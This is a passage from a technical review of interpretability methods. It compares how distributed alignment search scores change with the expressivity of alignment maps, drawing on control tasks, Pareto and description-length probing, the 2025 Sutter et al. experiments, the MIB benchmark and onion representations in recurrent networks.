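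*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of intervention methods on linguistic tasks, adapted the idea to DAS. Its control tasks keep each original task's division of inputs into two classes but replace the two correct next words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the effect on the original task minus the effect on the control task. The effect is measured as an odds ratio, which compares how likely the two answers are before and after the swap.

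The adapted control in *CausalGym* tests how easily a map class can join unrelated directions in that network, rather than how well it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang's probe had to learn a separate random tag for each word, but a map in the *CausalGym* control needs only one direction that separates the two classes and another that steers the output between "dog" and "give". A parasite feature combines two such directions. A test of memorisation would have to give each input a random value of the high-level variable and evaluate the map on new pairings of inputs seen in training, because nothing could predict the random value of an unseen input.

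Subtracting the control score also assumes that this score depends only on the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They concluded that hidden states can help with the control task even when its labels are random. The problem is probably worse for alignment maps, because the frozen layers after the swap produce the answer. A low control score may mean that the map is weak or that the network is hard to steer towards "dog".

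Researchers still use control tasks for probes, and they now design them around particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state would recover a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early positions in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the layers the researchers focused on beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A control for alignment maps could similarly target a suspected shortcut.

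### Pareto probing

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argued that neither accuracy nor simplicity can select a probe by itself. An unrestricted probe can extract as much information about the task from hidden states as from the original sentence, so its high accuracy is not evidence about the network. If simplicity alone matters, the best representation is a one-hot code, which only identifies the word. They therefore plotted accuracy against complexity and kept the Pareto frontier, the probes that no other probe beat on both.

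To vary the complexity of linear probes, they added a penalty on the nuclear norm of the probe's weight matrix $W$ to the usual loss:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*, \qquad \lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_j \sigma_j(W),$$

where $t_i$ is the correct label for hidden state $h_i$, $\sigma_j(W)$ are the singular values, and a larger $\lambda$ gives a simpler probe. For non-linear probes they shuffled the labels, trained the probe on them and used its accuracy on that same training set as the measure of complexity. This puts probes of any architecture on one axis. They then summarised each frontier by its hypervolume, the area beneath it, which is finite only if the researcher limits the range of complexity.

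The ranking of the representations depended heavily on the task. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, beat the language model BERT at every level of complexity. The ranking reversed in most languages on dependency parsing, which requires the grammatical structure of the whole sentence. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. In Marathi, fastText stayed slightly ahead, with 0.27 to BERT's 0.25.

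A trade-off curve for alignment maps follows the same approach as Pareto probing, which Sutter and colleagues named in 2025 as one proposed answer to a debate that probing researchers never settled. The frontier is easy to copy by plotting every trained map and keeping those whose interchange intervention accuracy no simpler map matches. No frontier or hypervolume for alignment maps seems to have been published yet.

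For the shuffled-label measure, a researcher could assign a random target output to each training intervention, train the map and use its training IIA as the horizontal coordinate. This would put linear maps and RevNets on the same scale. But the coordinate would depend on the network as well as the map, because the map can reach only the outputs that the later layers produce from some hidden state. The same RevNet could have different values on a trained network and an untrained copy, which would make the two curves harder to compare.

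The hypervolume seems less useful for alignment maps. It depends on the spacing of the horizontal axis, so switching from a parameter count to its logarithm could change which of two networks has the larger hypervolume. Pimentel and colleagues advised against reporting it without the curve.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number, the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Alice uses a probe to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states have a clear relationship to the labels, a simple probe can predict most of the labels and the message is short.

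Their variational code counts the cost of sending the probe's parameters $\theta$ explicitly:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over parameters that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, and the second counts the bits needed to correct the probe's predictions.

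Their online code avoids sending parameters. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with no model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \;\sum_{i=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_{j-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)},$$

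where $j$ numbers the blocks, $\theta_j$ are the parameters after training on the first $t_j$ labels, and $t_S = n$. A probe that needs few examples gives a shorter code.

At ELMo's lowest layer, a large probe scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the layer seems to encode the random tags better. Description length gives the opposite ranking, since the variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight, while description length never did.

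Probing researchers still use these codes, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025). The online code would be simple to apply to DAS. The labels would be the outputs that the algorithm predicts after each swap, and $p_\theta$ would be the probability the network assigns to them after the swap. For hierarchical equality, sending 640,000 answers without a model takes 640 kilobits, or one bit each, and a map that learns quickly would need far fewer.

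The resulting length would have three weaknesses as a measure of how well the algorithm fits:

- It would partly measure the network's confidence. If the network gives each right answer a probability of 0.6, each costs 0.74 bits, while at 0.99 it costs 0.01. Both networks have an IIA of 100%.
- Base–source pairs that share an input are not independent, so a map can do well on a later block because it has already seen many of the same inputs.
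- A spurious map can be cheap to describe. A one-coordinate linear swap that joins gender to verb number needs no more numbers than one that correctly transfers a variable.

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the variational code because its length depends on $\alpha$, which researchers can choose to favour the probes they prefer.

None of these measures can replace the ordered list, because each either leaves out some map classes or mixes the map's expressivity with properties of the network. A nested list makes the best main axis, and a control task or an online code can add information about each class.

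### Settings that move the curve

The map class is only one of the choices that affect IIA. A researcher who widens the class and changes another setting at the same time cannot tell which change raised the score.

Intervention size has a large effect on IIA. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that mean IIA rose with both intervention size and RevNet width in experiments with one-layer RevNets on hierarchical equality. But more coordinates do not always help. If one variable's block covers the entire hidden state, the swap replaces the base with the source, and the network gives its output for the source. For the left equality variable, that output is correct only when base and source agree on whether the right pair is equal, which happens about half the time in a balanced test set. Similarly, a linear swap's freedom, $m(d-m)$, is greatest when the block covers half the layer and zero when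 it covers all of it.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation instead of running a separate search for each size. It starts with soft swaps, which blend the base and source values in each coordinate according to a learned mask, and gradually makes them all-or-nothing. Learning the size saves time, but the size may differ from one point on the curve to the next, so each point should be labeled with its learned size.

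The number of training interventions matters more for wide classes of alignment maps, which need more data to generalise. The number of base–source pairs can be misleading, because 1,000 inputs already make a million pairs, so a curve should also give the number of distinct inputs.

Searching more layers and token positions raises the best score even if the map class stays the same, because there are more candidates to choose from. The arithmetic study screened four layers at two positions each, then compared three random seeds at the best location. To compare map classes fairly, researchers can run the same search for each class and select the best candidate on tuning data, or show every layer separately, as Sutter and colleagues did in 2026.

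Curves can also differ in what counts as a match. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair as a success only if the network matches the algorithm for every high-level variable. With two variables that each match on 90% of pairs, this score can range from 80% to 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap. Some tasks have no single right answer; for example, many plural verbs can follow a plural subject. For their gender task, Sutter and colleagues therefore reported odds, which have no 100% ceiling and cannot share an axis with IIA.

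### What a complete curve reports

A reader needs the following information to interpret a curve or reproduce it:

- The map classes in order, with the depth and width of each RevNet and a note wherever one class does not contain the one before.
- The intervention size, the layers and positions searched, and the number of training interventions for every point.
- The number of random seeds, with both the mean and the best IIA. The best run is closer to the ideal curve, while the mean shows how reliably training finds a good map. The best score also rises with the number of attempts: if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the mean on average. Sutter and colleagues showed both in their main 2025 comparison, with ten seeds and a 95% confidence interval around the mean.
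- The network's own accuracy without interventions, on the same test inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes reached an IIA above this accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself. If the researchers removed inputs that the network gets wrong, as they did in the 2026 study, they should say so.
- The score of an inert block, which is about 50% on a balanced test of hierarchical equality.
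- The untrained curve, with new maps trained on several randomly initialised copies of the network, using the same classes, seeds and amount of data.
- The data split, including the sizes of the training, tuning and test sets and whether the test set contains new inputs or only new pairings of old ones.

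## What do the measured curves look like?

Most evidence on how IIA changes with expressivity comes from a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Sutter and colleagues. They trained identity, orthogonal and RevNet maps on small feed-forward networks and on language models of up to 410 million parameters, both before and after the networks had learned their tasks. Their graphs mostly plot IIA against layer or training step, with a separate bar or line for each map class, so a reader has to compare the classes at one layer or step to see a trade-off curve.

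### Hierarchical equality, layer by layer

The first set of curves uses the small hierarchical equality network, which gets more than 99% of inputs right after training. For each combination of algorithm, layer and map class, the researchers ran ten searches with different random seeds. They trained the maps on 1,280,000 interventions and tested them on 10,000 others. The RevNets had ten layers with a hidden size of 16.

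| Algorithm | Identity map | Orthogonal map | 10-layer RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | generally the lowest | falls substantially at layer 3 | near 100% at every layer |
| Left equality relation | generally the lowest | falls substantially at layer 3 | near 100% at every layer |
| Identity of first argument | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

With orthogonal maps, the first layer is the easiest to align, matching what Geiger and colleagues reported in 2023. This difference between layers disappears with the RevNet. A researcher who used only orthogonal maps would conclude that the network keeps the equality variables in its early layers and that they are hard to reach by layer 3.

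The algorithm that copies the first object into a variable is the exception, because no map class raises it above the score of an inert block. To match this algorithm, a swap must carry the source's first object into the base precisely enough for later layers to compare it with the base's second object. Carrying over only whether two objects were equal is not enough.

Theorem 1 suggests that a good enough map should exist even here, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason their RevNet missed it. The network does not discard the identity of the first object, since no two inputs shared a hidden state in any of ten samples of 1,280,000, but it keeps that information in a form that is hard to use. They measured the distance between the closest hidden states in their sample, first for inputs that agree on both equality variables and then for inputs that differ on at least one:

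| Where | Closest pair, same equality values | Closest pair, different equality values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Layer 1 | 0.00057 | 0.011 | 19 |
| Layer 3 | 0.00033 | 0.015 | 45 |

The network gives nearly identical representations to inputs that it can treat alike, so a map must magnify tiny differences to tell individual objects apart. The researchers concluded that their RevNet probably lacked the capacity to do this. It could fit a training set of 1,000 interventions, but it did not exceed 55% accuracy on a training set of 1,280,000. The low score therefore reflects the limits of this RevNet as well as the network's representations, and a larger RevNet might raise it.

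The score also changes as the network trains. For the same algorithm, the maps reached some alignment during the first half of training, especially at layer 3, and lost it in the second half.

### Wider RevNets and an untrained network

The ten-layer RevNet gives only one non-linear point per layer. To fill in the part of the curve below it, Sutter and colleagues trained one-layer RevNets of increasing width on the finished network. Mean IIA rose with width and intervention size across the network's layers, most clearly for the two equality algorithms.

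They then trained a fresh network for two epochs and fitted maps from several classes at intervals during training, keeping the best of five seeds. With an intervention size of 8, the most expressive RevNet scored above 80% at layer 1 while the network's weights were still random. An inert block scores about 50% here, so the RevNet closed at least 60% of the gap between that score and 100%.

The simpler maps started with lower IIA and improved gradually as the network learned. The trained and untrained curves therefore differ most for the less expressive maps. In the untrained network, later layers were easier to align than earlier ones, whereas the reverse is true for orthogonal maps after training.

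### Networks trained to follow a known algorithm

In the experiments so far, nobody knows which algorithm the network really uses. Sutter and colleagues removed that uncertainty in an appendix, with a task that has six objects instead of four:

$$\big((x_1 = x_2) \wedge (x_3 = x_4)\big) \vee \big((x_3 = x_4) \wedge (x_5 = x_6)\big).$$

By the distributive law, this is the same as $(x_3 = x_4) \wedge \big((x_1 = x_2) \vee (x_5 = x_6)\big)$, so there are two natural algorithms. And-Or-And stores the two conjunctions of the first formula and joins them with "or". And-Or stores whether $x_3 = x_4$ and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, then joins these with "and". The network has three layers of 24 neurons.

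On normally trained networks, orthogonal maps gave And-Or a higher IIA than And-Or-And, whose IIA fell towards 50% in the later layers. The correct answer differs from the base's answer in half of the test set, so an inert block again scores 50%. Ten-layer RevNets reached almost 100% IIA for both algorithms at every layer. On untrained networks, non-linear maps often exceeded 80%.

Results for one-layer RevNets were less uniform. A hidden size of 4 was enough for a near-perfect score on And-Or-And, but And-Or did not reach a perfect score at the second layer at any width the researchers tried. Linear IIA for And-Or-And rose early in the network's training and then fell in the last two layers, while the RevNet scores stayed high. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may first store these variables linearly and later switch to a non-linear code.

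For the controlled test, they trained one network to implement And-Or-And and another to implement And-Or. They used interchange intervention training, which reverses DAS by fixing the alignment map and adjusting the network's weights until swaps have the right effect. The fixed map was the identity, and each variable got 12 neurons of the second layer. The training examples were split equally between no swap, a swap of the first variable, a swap of the second, and a swap of both. They then froze each network and searched for maps in the usual way. The table gives the approximate IIA at the second layer.

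| Network trained to use | Tested algorithm | Identity and orthogonal maps | 10-layer RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | 100% | near 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | 75% | near 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | 100% | 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | 65% | 100% |

The simpler maps separate the right algorithm from the wrong one by 25 to 35 points, while the RevNet hardly separates them. This is stronger evidence than the RevNet's high scores on ordinary networks, where one could argue that the network really does store the variables in a tangled form. Here the researchers know which algorithm they trained into the network.

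However, the design favours simple maps. Sutter and colleagues trained each network until the identity map worked, so the identity map was bound to score well on the right algorithm. They did not train a network that stored its variables along a curve, which could produce the opposite failure, in which orthogonal maps miss the true algorithm.

### Indirect object identification in language models

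The second main task, indirect object identification, comes from earlier interpretability work on language models. The model reads a prompt such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with the recipient's name, here Juana. Only the first tokens of the two names count as possible answers, so a guess is right about half the time.

The algorithm under test has a single variable, which records the order of the names. If the person named first is the giver, the pattern is ABAB and the algorithm outputs the second name. If the second is the giver, the pattern is ABBA and it outputs the first. Juana and Kristi's sentence is ABBA, so swapping in the variable's value from an ABAB source sentence should make the model answer "Kristi".

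Sutter and colleagues tested this on four models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. In each model they intervened at the middle layer, with a block that covered half of the hidden state, and trained each map for two passes over a million interventions. The RevNets had a hidden size of 64.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but RevNets reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised copies of all four. For the 410M model, this result disappears when the test sentences use new names. The two smaller models' untrained curves lie above their trained curves at the expressive end. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the hidden states of small models bunch together in a few directions late in training (saturation), so the RevNet can no longer extract the necessary information.

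The most detailed published curves cover the training of the 410M model, which starts to solve the task at around step 3,000. The table lists the scores for each map class.

| Map class | Untrained | Step 1,000 | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | roughly follows the model's accuracy | roughly follows the model's accuracy | close to 100% |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | below the deeper RevNets | below the deeper RevNets | 100% |
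| RevNet, 4 layers | near 100% | noticeable dip | near 100% |
| RevNet, 8 layers | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |

Each column is a trade-off curve. In the untrained model, the curve climbs and reaches 100% at four layers. In the fully trained model, it is almost flat because every class of map does well. Training therefore lets simpler maps reach 100%.

Early in training, language models tend to learn how often each word occurs before they learn to use context. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the 410M model is in this phase at step 1,000 and mostly ignores its hidden states when it chooses the next word. Swapping those states would then have little effect on the output, which could explain the dip in IIA at that step. The four-layer RevNet did poorly in these conditions, but the eight-layer one did not. If this explanation is right, IIA can fall because a model has become harder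 to steer, even when the map class and the algorithm stay the same.

### Late successes and failed seeds

On the untrained 31M model, the map's training loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then dropped suddenly, more than three quarters of the way through a run of about 7,800 steps with 256 interventions each. If the researchers had stopped at step 5,000, they would have reported finding no alignment. They compare the drop to grokking, in which a network improves abruptly after a long period without progress. For the 31M and 70M models, they also had to raise the learning rate tenfold and use more precise arithmetic to make the maps converge.

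The searches on the small feed-forward networks could have stopped before such a drop. Training ended after five epochs (1,000 steps) without an improvement of at least 0.001, and the flat stretch in the 31M run lasted twice as long. The two settings differ too much to conclude that any particular score in the hierarchical equality experiments is too low, but a low score there could come from a search that ended too early.

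Sutter and colleagues also repeated the language-model experiment on five versions of the 410M model that other researchers had trained from different random seeds. Most of the results held, with two exceptions:

- The model trained from seed 4 never learned the task.
- The model trained from seed 3 learned the task, but none of the alignment maps, including the RevNets, aligned well with it.

The researchers think the search probably failed on seed 3, and say they lacked the computing resources to tune it extensively. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which implies that a suitable map should exist for a model that solves the task, although a RevNet of that size may be unable to represent it. A single run is therefore weak evidence, since a researcher with only the third model would have seen a RevNet do badly on a task that the model can solve.

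### Comparing map types on larger models

The Pythia models are small by current standards. The best comparison for larger models comes from *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which covers models of up to 8 billion parameters. One half of the benchmark tests how well a method can find a high-level variable in a hidden state. Methods do this with a function that re-describes the hidden state, called a featurizer in the paper. An alignment map is one kind of featurizer.

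They compared five methods:

- **Full vector.** The swap replaces the whole hidden state at one layer and token position.
- **Masked neurons.** The method learns which neurons to swap. This is an identity map with a learned partition.
- **Masked principal components.** Principal component analysis (PCA) first rotates the hidden state so that its coordinates follow the directions in which the data vary most. The method then learns which coordinates to swap.
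- **Masked sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.** An SAE is a separately trained network that describes each hidden state with a few active features out of a very large set. The method learns which features to swap.
- **DAS.** Gradient descent learns the subspace itself.

The first, second and fifth methods form a rough order of expressivity, because any group of neurons is also a subspace that a rotation could find. A masked PCA is also a special case of a rotation. SAEs do not fit into this order because an SAE only approximately reconstructs the hidden state, so it is not an invertible map.

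The tasks include multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with four lettered options. Mueller and colleagues tested two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. If the base has options A to D and the source's correct answer is in second place, swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "B", whatever letter the source used there. Another task, RAVEL, asks for facts about cities. A swap should, for example, change the continent the model assigns to a city without changing its country or language.

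The table gives results for Google's language model Gemma-2 2B. Each cell has the mean IIA across layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses.

| Method | Position of correct option | Letter of correct option | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 44% (77%) | 61% (100%) | 48% (62%) |
| Masked neurons | 63% (84%) | 84% (99%) | 66% (71%) |
| Masked PCA | 52% (81%) | 57% (96%) | 63% (70%) |
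| Masked SAE | 51% (65%) | 73% (90%) | 64% (72%) |
| DAS | 77% (93%) | 95% (97%) | 75% (85%) |

Learning which neurons to swap raised the mean by 18 to 23 points over swapping the full vector, and learning a rotation added another 9 to 14. DAS has the highest mean in 17 of the benchmark's 18 combinations of model and variable scored by IIA. The exception is the carry digit in addition on Gemma-2, where every method scored poorly.

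DAS does less well if we compare only the best layers. It ranks first alone in 11 of the 18 combinations, ties for first in two and loses in five. Four of the five losses are on the letter of the correct option, where the full vector scores 99% or 100%. The full vector most likely scores so high because, late in the network, the hidden state at the last token mostly determines which letter comes next. Replacing the whole state makes the model give the source's answer, as the algorithm predicts. This does not work for the position variable, because there the right answer is a letter from the base.

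In these four cases, the measured score falls as the method becomes more expressive. DAS could in principle match the full-vector swap, because a rotation with a block as large as the layer would be identical to that swap. It probably scores lower because it searches for a subspace of a fixed, smaller size, while the full-vector swap covers every coordinate. The comparison therefore changes both the intervention size and the map class.

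Mueller and colleagues also excluded every example where the model got the base or the source input wrong. This makes IIA easier to interpret, because a failed swap cannot be due to the model failing on the original inputs, but the scores then describe only inputs the model gets right. The comparison includes only trained models, so it has no curve for an untrained one.

The other half of the benchmark does use trade-off curves, but they plot performance against the size of a circuit, a subset of a network's connections that should reproduce its behaviour. Mueller and colleagues argue that a method should not be judged on a circuit of one arbitrary size. They therefore measure performance at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and report the area under the resulting curve. They report no such curve for featurizers, which they rank on IIA alone. This ranking favours more expressive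 featurizers because it has no penalty for expressivity.

### Non-linear featurizers in a competition

A later competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, extended the comparison to non-linear maps. Participants submitted trained featurizers, their inverses, and the coordinates that hold each variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes one featurizer that adds a small neural network to DAS. It also describes a simplified version that the organisers consider less expressive.

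The non-linear featurizer had mean scores of 83%, 70% and 72% on the three city attributes, and best-layer scores of 89%, 78% and 79%. In the benchmark's original results, DAS had mean scores of 75% for continent, 57% or 58% for country, and 62% or 63% for language, depending on the model. If the non-linear featurizer's scores are also in that order, its means were higher by about 8 points on continent, 12 on country and 9 on language.

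The gains go in the direction that the curves from smaller networks would predict, though the two sets of scores come from separate evaluations. The gains cannot show whether the non-linear featurizer found something in the model that DAS had missed. The organisers warn that non-linear featurizers are highly expressive and might locate almost any variable. Testing an untrained model would be a useful check, because a similar gain there would suggest that the extra points come from the featurizer. The non-linear featurizer also has no scores for several other combinations of task and model, so the results give no complete curve even for the trained models.

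### Work from 2026

Recent studies have mostly compared linear methods with one another. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) replace the gradient search with a matching procedure. They swap many candidate parts of the network, such as groups of neurons or principal components, and record how each swap changes the output. They do the same for each variable in the algorithm. Then they use optimal transport, which pairs two collections with the least total mismatch, to match variables to the parts whose swaps have similar effects.

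On the multiple-choice task with Gemma-2 2B, swaps of principal components chosen in this way came within 3.5 percentage points of a full DAS search. This small gap suggests that a learned rotation adds little once the search has found the right place. DAS had a larger lead over masked PCA on the benchmark, 93% against 81% at the best layer for the position variable, but the benchmark used a different selection procedure. On four-bit binary addition in a small recurrent network, principal components did better than individual neurons.

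Chang and colleagues also tune the strength of the swap. For a single direction $q$ of length 1, their intervention is

$$h' = h_b + \lambda\, q\,\big(q \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. With $\lambda = 1$ this is an ordinary orthogonal swap. With any other value, the read direction $q$ and the write direction $\lambda q$ no longer satisfy $q \cdot p = 1$, so no alignment map can produce the swap. A score obtained with a tuned strength therefore cannot be placed on a trade-off curve without a further run at $\lambda = 1$.

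Sutter and colleagues' 2026 paper on parasite features covers only the less expressive part of the curve, from rotations to slightly wider linear maps.

### How few full curves exist

Only the 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues appears to combine several map classes, several seeds and an untrained copy of the network, as a full curve should. It covers two tasks with small feed-forward networks and one language task, and its largest model has 410 million parameters. Its map classes are not all nested, and it includes no control task. For models with billions of parameters, there are scores for several linear methods and a few for non-linear featurizers, but there seems to be no published curve that includes both RevNets and an untrained copy.

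The computing time these experiments need may be one reason. For hierarchical equality, testing three algorithms at three layers with three map classes and ten seeds takes 270 searches for each intervention size. The experiments on feed-forward networks ran for three weeks on ten desktop computers. The Pythia experiments took only about 30 hours on one graphics processor, but a larger model has more layers and token positions to search, and each one needs its own set of maps.

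Methods like PLOT could reduce that computation. Chang and colleagues used their matching procedure to choose promising locations, then ran DAS only there. On the multiple-choice task, this was about 20 times faster than a full DAS search and almost as accurate. A researcher could train every map class at those locations, although a search that uses only linear swaps may miss places where the network stores a variable non-linearly.

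## How should the shape of a curve be read?

Very different networks can produce curves of the same shape. The obvious reading of each common shape is sometimes wrong, but one or two further measurements can usually show whether it is correct.

### High from orthogonal maps onward

The curve for the fully trained 410M Pythia model on indirect object identification has this shape, with close to 100% accuracy for orthogonal maps and for every RevNet. The model appears to store the variable in a linear subspace and compute with it. A narrow class of maps is less able than a wide one to reach high accuracy when the model doesn't implement the algorithm, so no other shape is better evidence that it does.

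The block may still carry more than the variable. A late swap of most of the hidden state can score near 100% simply because the algorithm predicts the source's answer, as with the letter of the correct option in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. The most informative pairs are those where the algorithm's answer differs from both the base's and the source's. They make up a quarter of all pairs in a balanced test of hierarchical equality with the left variable swapped, and a block that copies the source's answer gets all of them wrong.

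A wrong algorithm can also score well above chance. When Sutter and colleagues trained a network to follow And-Or-And, And-Or still scored about 75% with orthogonal maps. A researcher who tested only And-Or might have blamed the missing 25 points on a poor search. Testing rival algorithms with the same map class would expose the mistake. A rotation can also join two unrelated directions, as in the gender example, so it is worth deleting the subspace to check whether the network can still do the task.

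### A jump at one class, then flat

Suppose IIA is 55% for single neurons and rotations, then 95% for one-layer RevNets and every wider class. The network may store the variable in a non-linear form that a single RevNet layer can undo, or one-layer RevNets may be the first class with enough freedom to produce the algorithm's answers on their own. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when comparing rotations with rotation+linear maps. They called the difference in scores "not itself diagnostic", because networks may well use representations that rotations miss.

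If the untrained model's curve jumps at the same class of maps, the maps' expressivity is enough to explain the jump. If it stays low there, training has put something into the hidden states that maps in this class can pick up, though that need not be the algorithm being tested.

Swapping too few dimensions can also cause a jump. Suppose a network places the days of the week on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Thursday's gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. A more flexible map could convert the plane to polar coordinates and swap only the angle, so at an intervention size of 1 the curve would jump somewhere beyond the linear classes. At an intervention size of 2, a rotation can swap the whole plane, and the jump disappears. Rerunning the curve with larger intervention sizes therefore distinguishes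 a variable that needs several dimensions from one that needs a non-linear map.

Researchers who study linear representations make the same distinction. Some hold that a feature can be linear and still take up several dimensions, as long as it behaves linearly when networks add or scale it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines DAS with a low-rank orthogonal matrix, so that each swap covers a $k$-dimensional subspace, which suits such features. According to its title, Llama, Meta's family of language models, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. If that is right, a model can reason about a concept that wraps around without using a calculation that wraps around, and a circle in the hidden states would not by itself show how the model computes.

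### A late jump that is correct

Sometimes a network does store a variable non-linearly, and a curve that is low for every linear class of alignment maps and high for more expressive classes correctly reflects this. To show that this is the case, a researcher needs a specific idea of the storage format and an intervention built for it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) does this for small recurrent networks.

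A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single hidden state. The networks in this study were gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which a gate for each neuron controls how much of its old value the new token overwrites. The task was to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order, so the hidden state at the end of the input had to store the whole sequence. The researchers trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 neurons on a million sequences, and all of them learned the task.

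Their first hypothesis was that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. They tested it with a version of DAS that learns both a rotation and which rotated coordinates belong to each position. In one example, the base is X d Y c and the source is b 4 a 1. Replacing positions 1 and 3 of the base with those of the source should make the network output b d a c. The whole output sequence has to be right, so a failed search scores near 0% here, not 50%.

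The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. The network receives each token it outputs as its next input, so it could use these pairs to look up which token follows.

| Number of neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear swap, one token per subspace | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
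| Linear swap, pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion intervention | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Linear swaps work on the large networks but fail completely on the two smallest, even though those two still repeat at least 95% of sequences correctly. How the gates close suggests why. In the 1,024-neuron network, they close sharply and at different positions for different neurons, so each token is stored in its own neurons. In the 64-neuron network, all the gates close gradually and together, so each later token is stored in the same neurons at a smaller scale.

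Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation. In their toy version each token has one direction, and each position shrinks it by a factor of 0.4. The sequence A, B, C becomes

$$h = A + 0.4\,B + 0.16\,C.$$

The scales of the later tokens never sum to more than two-thirds of the first token's scale, so the output layer picks A. The network then receives A as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves B as the largest term. For the sequence A, A, the state is $1.4A$. Both positions lie along the same direction, so no subspace can hold one without the other.

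Their intervention replaces the token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron. The vector $E$ for each token and the scaling parameters $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned while the network stays frozen. With 64 neurons this makes 2,176 learned numbers, against 2,016 free numbers in a rotation of the same state. The onion intervention succeeds because it has the right form, with hardly any more parameters than the linear search that failed.

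Several controls make the non-linear reading credible:

- **The search works on networks of this size.** The researchers trained GRUs that do not receive their own outputs while repeating, and so cannot peel off one token at a time. With 64 neurons, linear swaps of token pairs reached 95% on these networks. The failures on the original networks are therefore unlikely to come from DAS itself.
- **The intervention needs position-dependent scaling.** When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, accuracy fell to 21%.
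- **The intervention fails where it should.** On the 64-neuron networks without feedback, it reached only 41%.

The onion intervention also works on the large networks, where linear subspaces explain the behaviour just as well. One proposed explanation is that gates closing one after another resemble gradual decay closely enough for the intervention to imitate them. An 87% success rate is therefore good evidence for an onion representation only because swapping linear subspaces succeeds about 0% of the time on the same network.

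The intervention is also not quite an interchange intervention, because the researcher supplies the old and new tokens instead of reading them from the hidden states. Csordás and colleagues show that the two are equivalent if a separate probe can read the sequence from the state, and their onion probe read it with 97% accuracy on the 64-neuron networks. The onion's representation also contains more numbers than the hidden state, so it is not an alignment map in the strict sense, and its 87% score should not be plotted on the same curve as a rotation's score.

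A standard series of RevNets might have missed the onion representation. On the 64-neuron networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences and a general-purpose non-linear probe recovered 4%. Probes and alignment maps are different tools, but the result suggests that extra expressivity of the wrong kind may add little. The curve for such a network could stay near zero for every class of map, even though its code is simple and regular.

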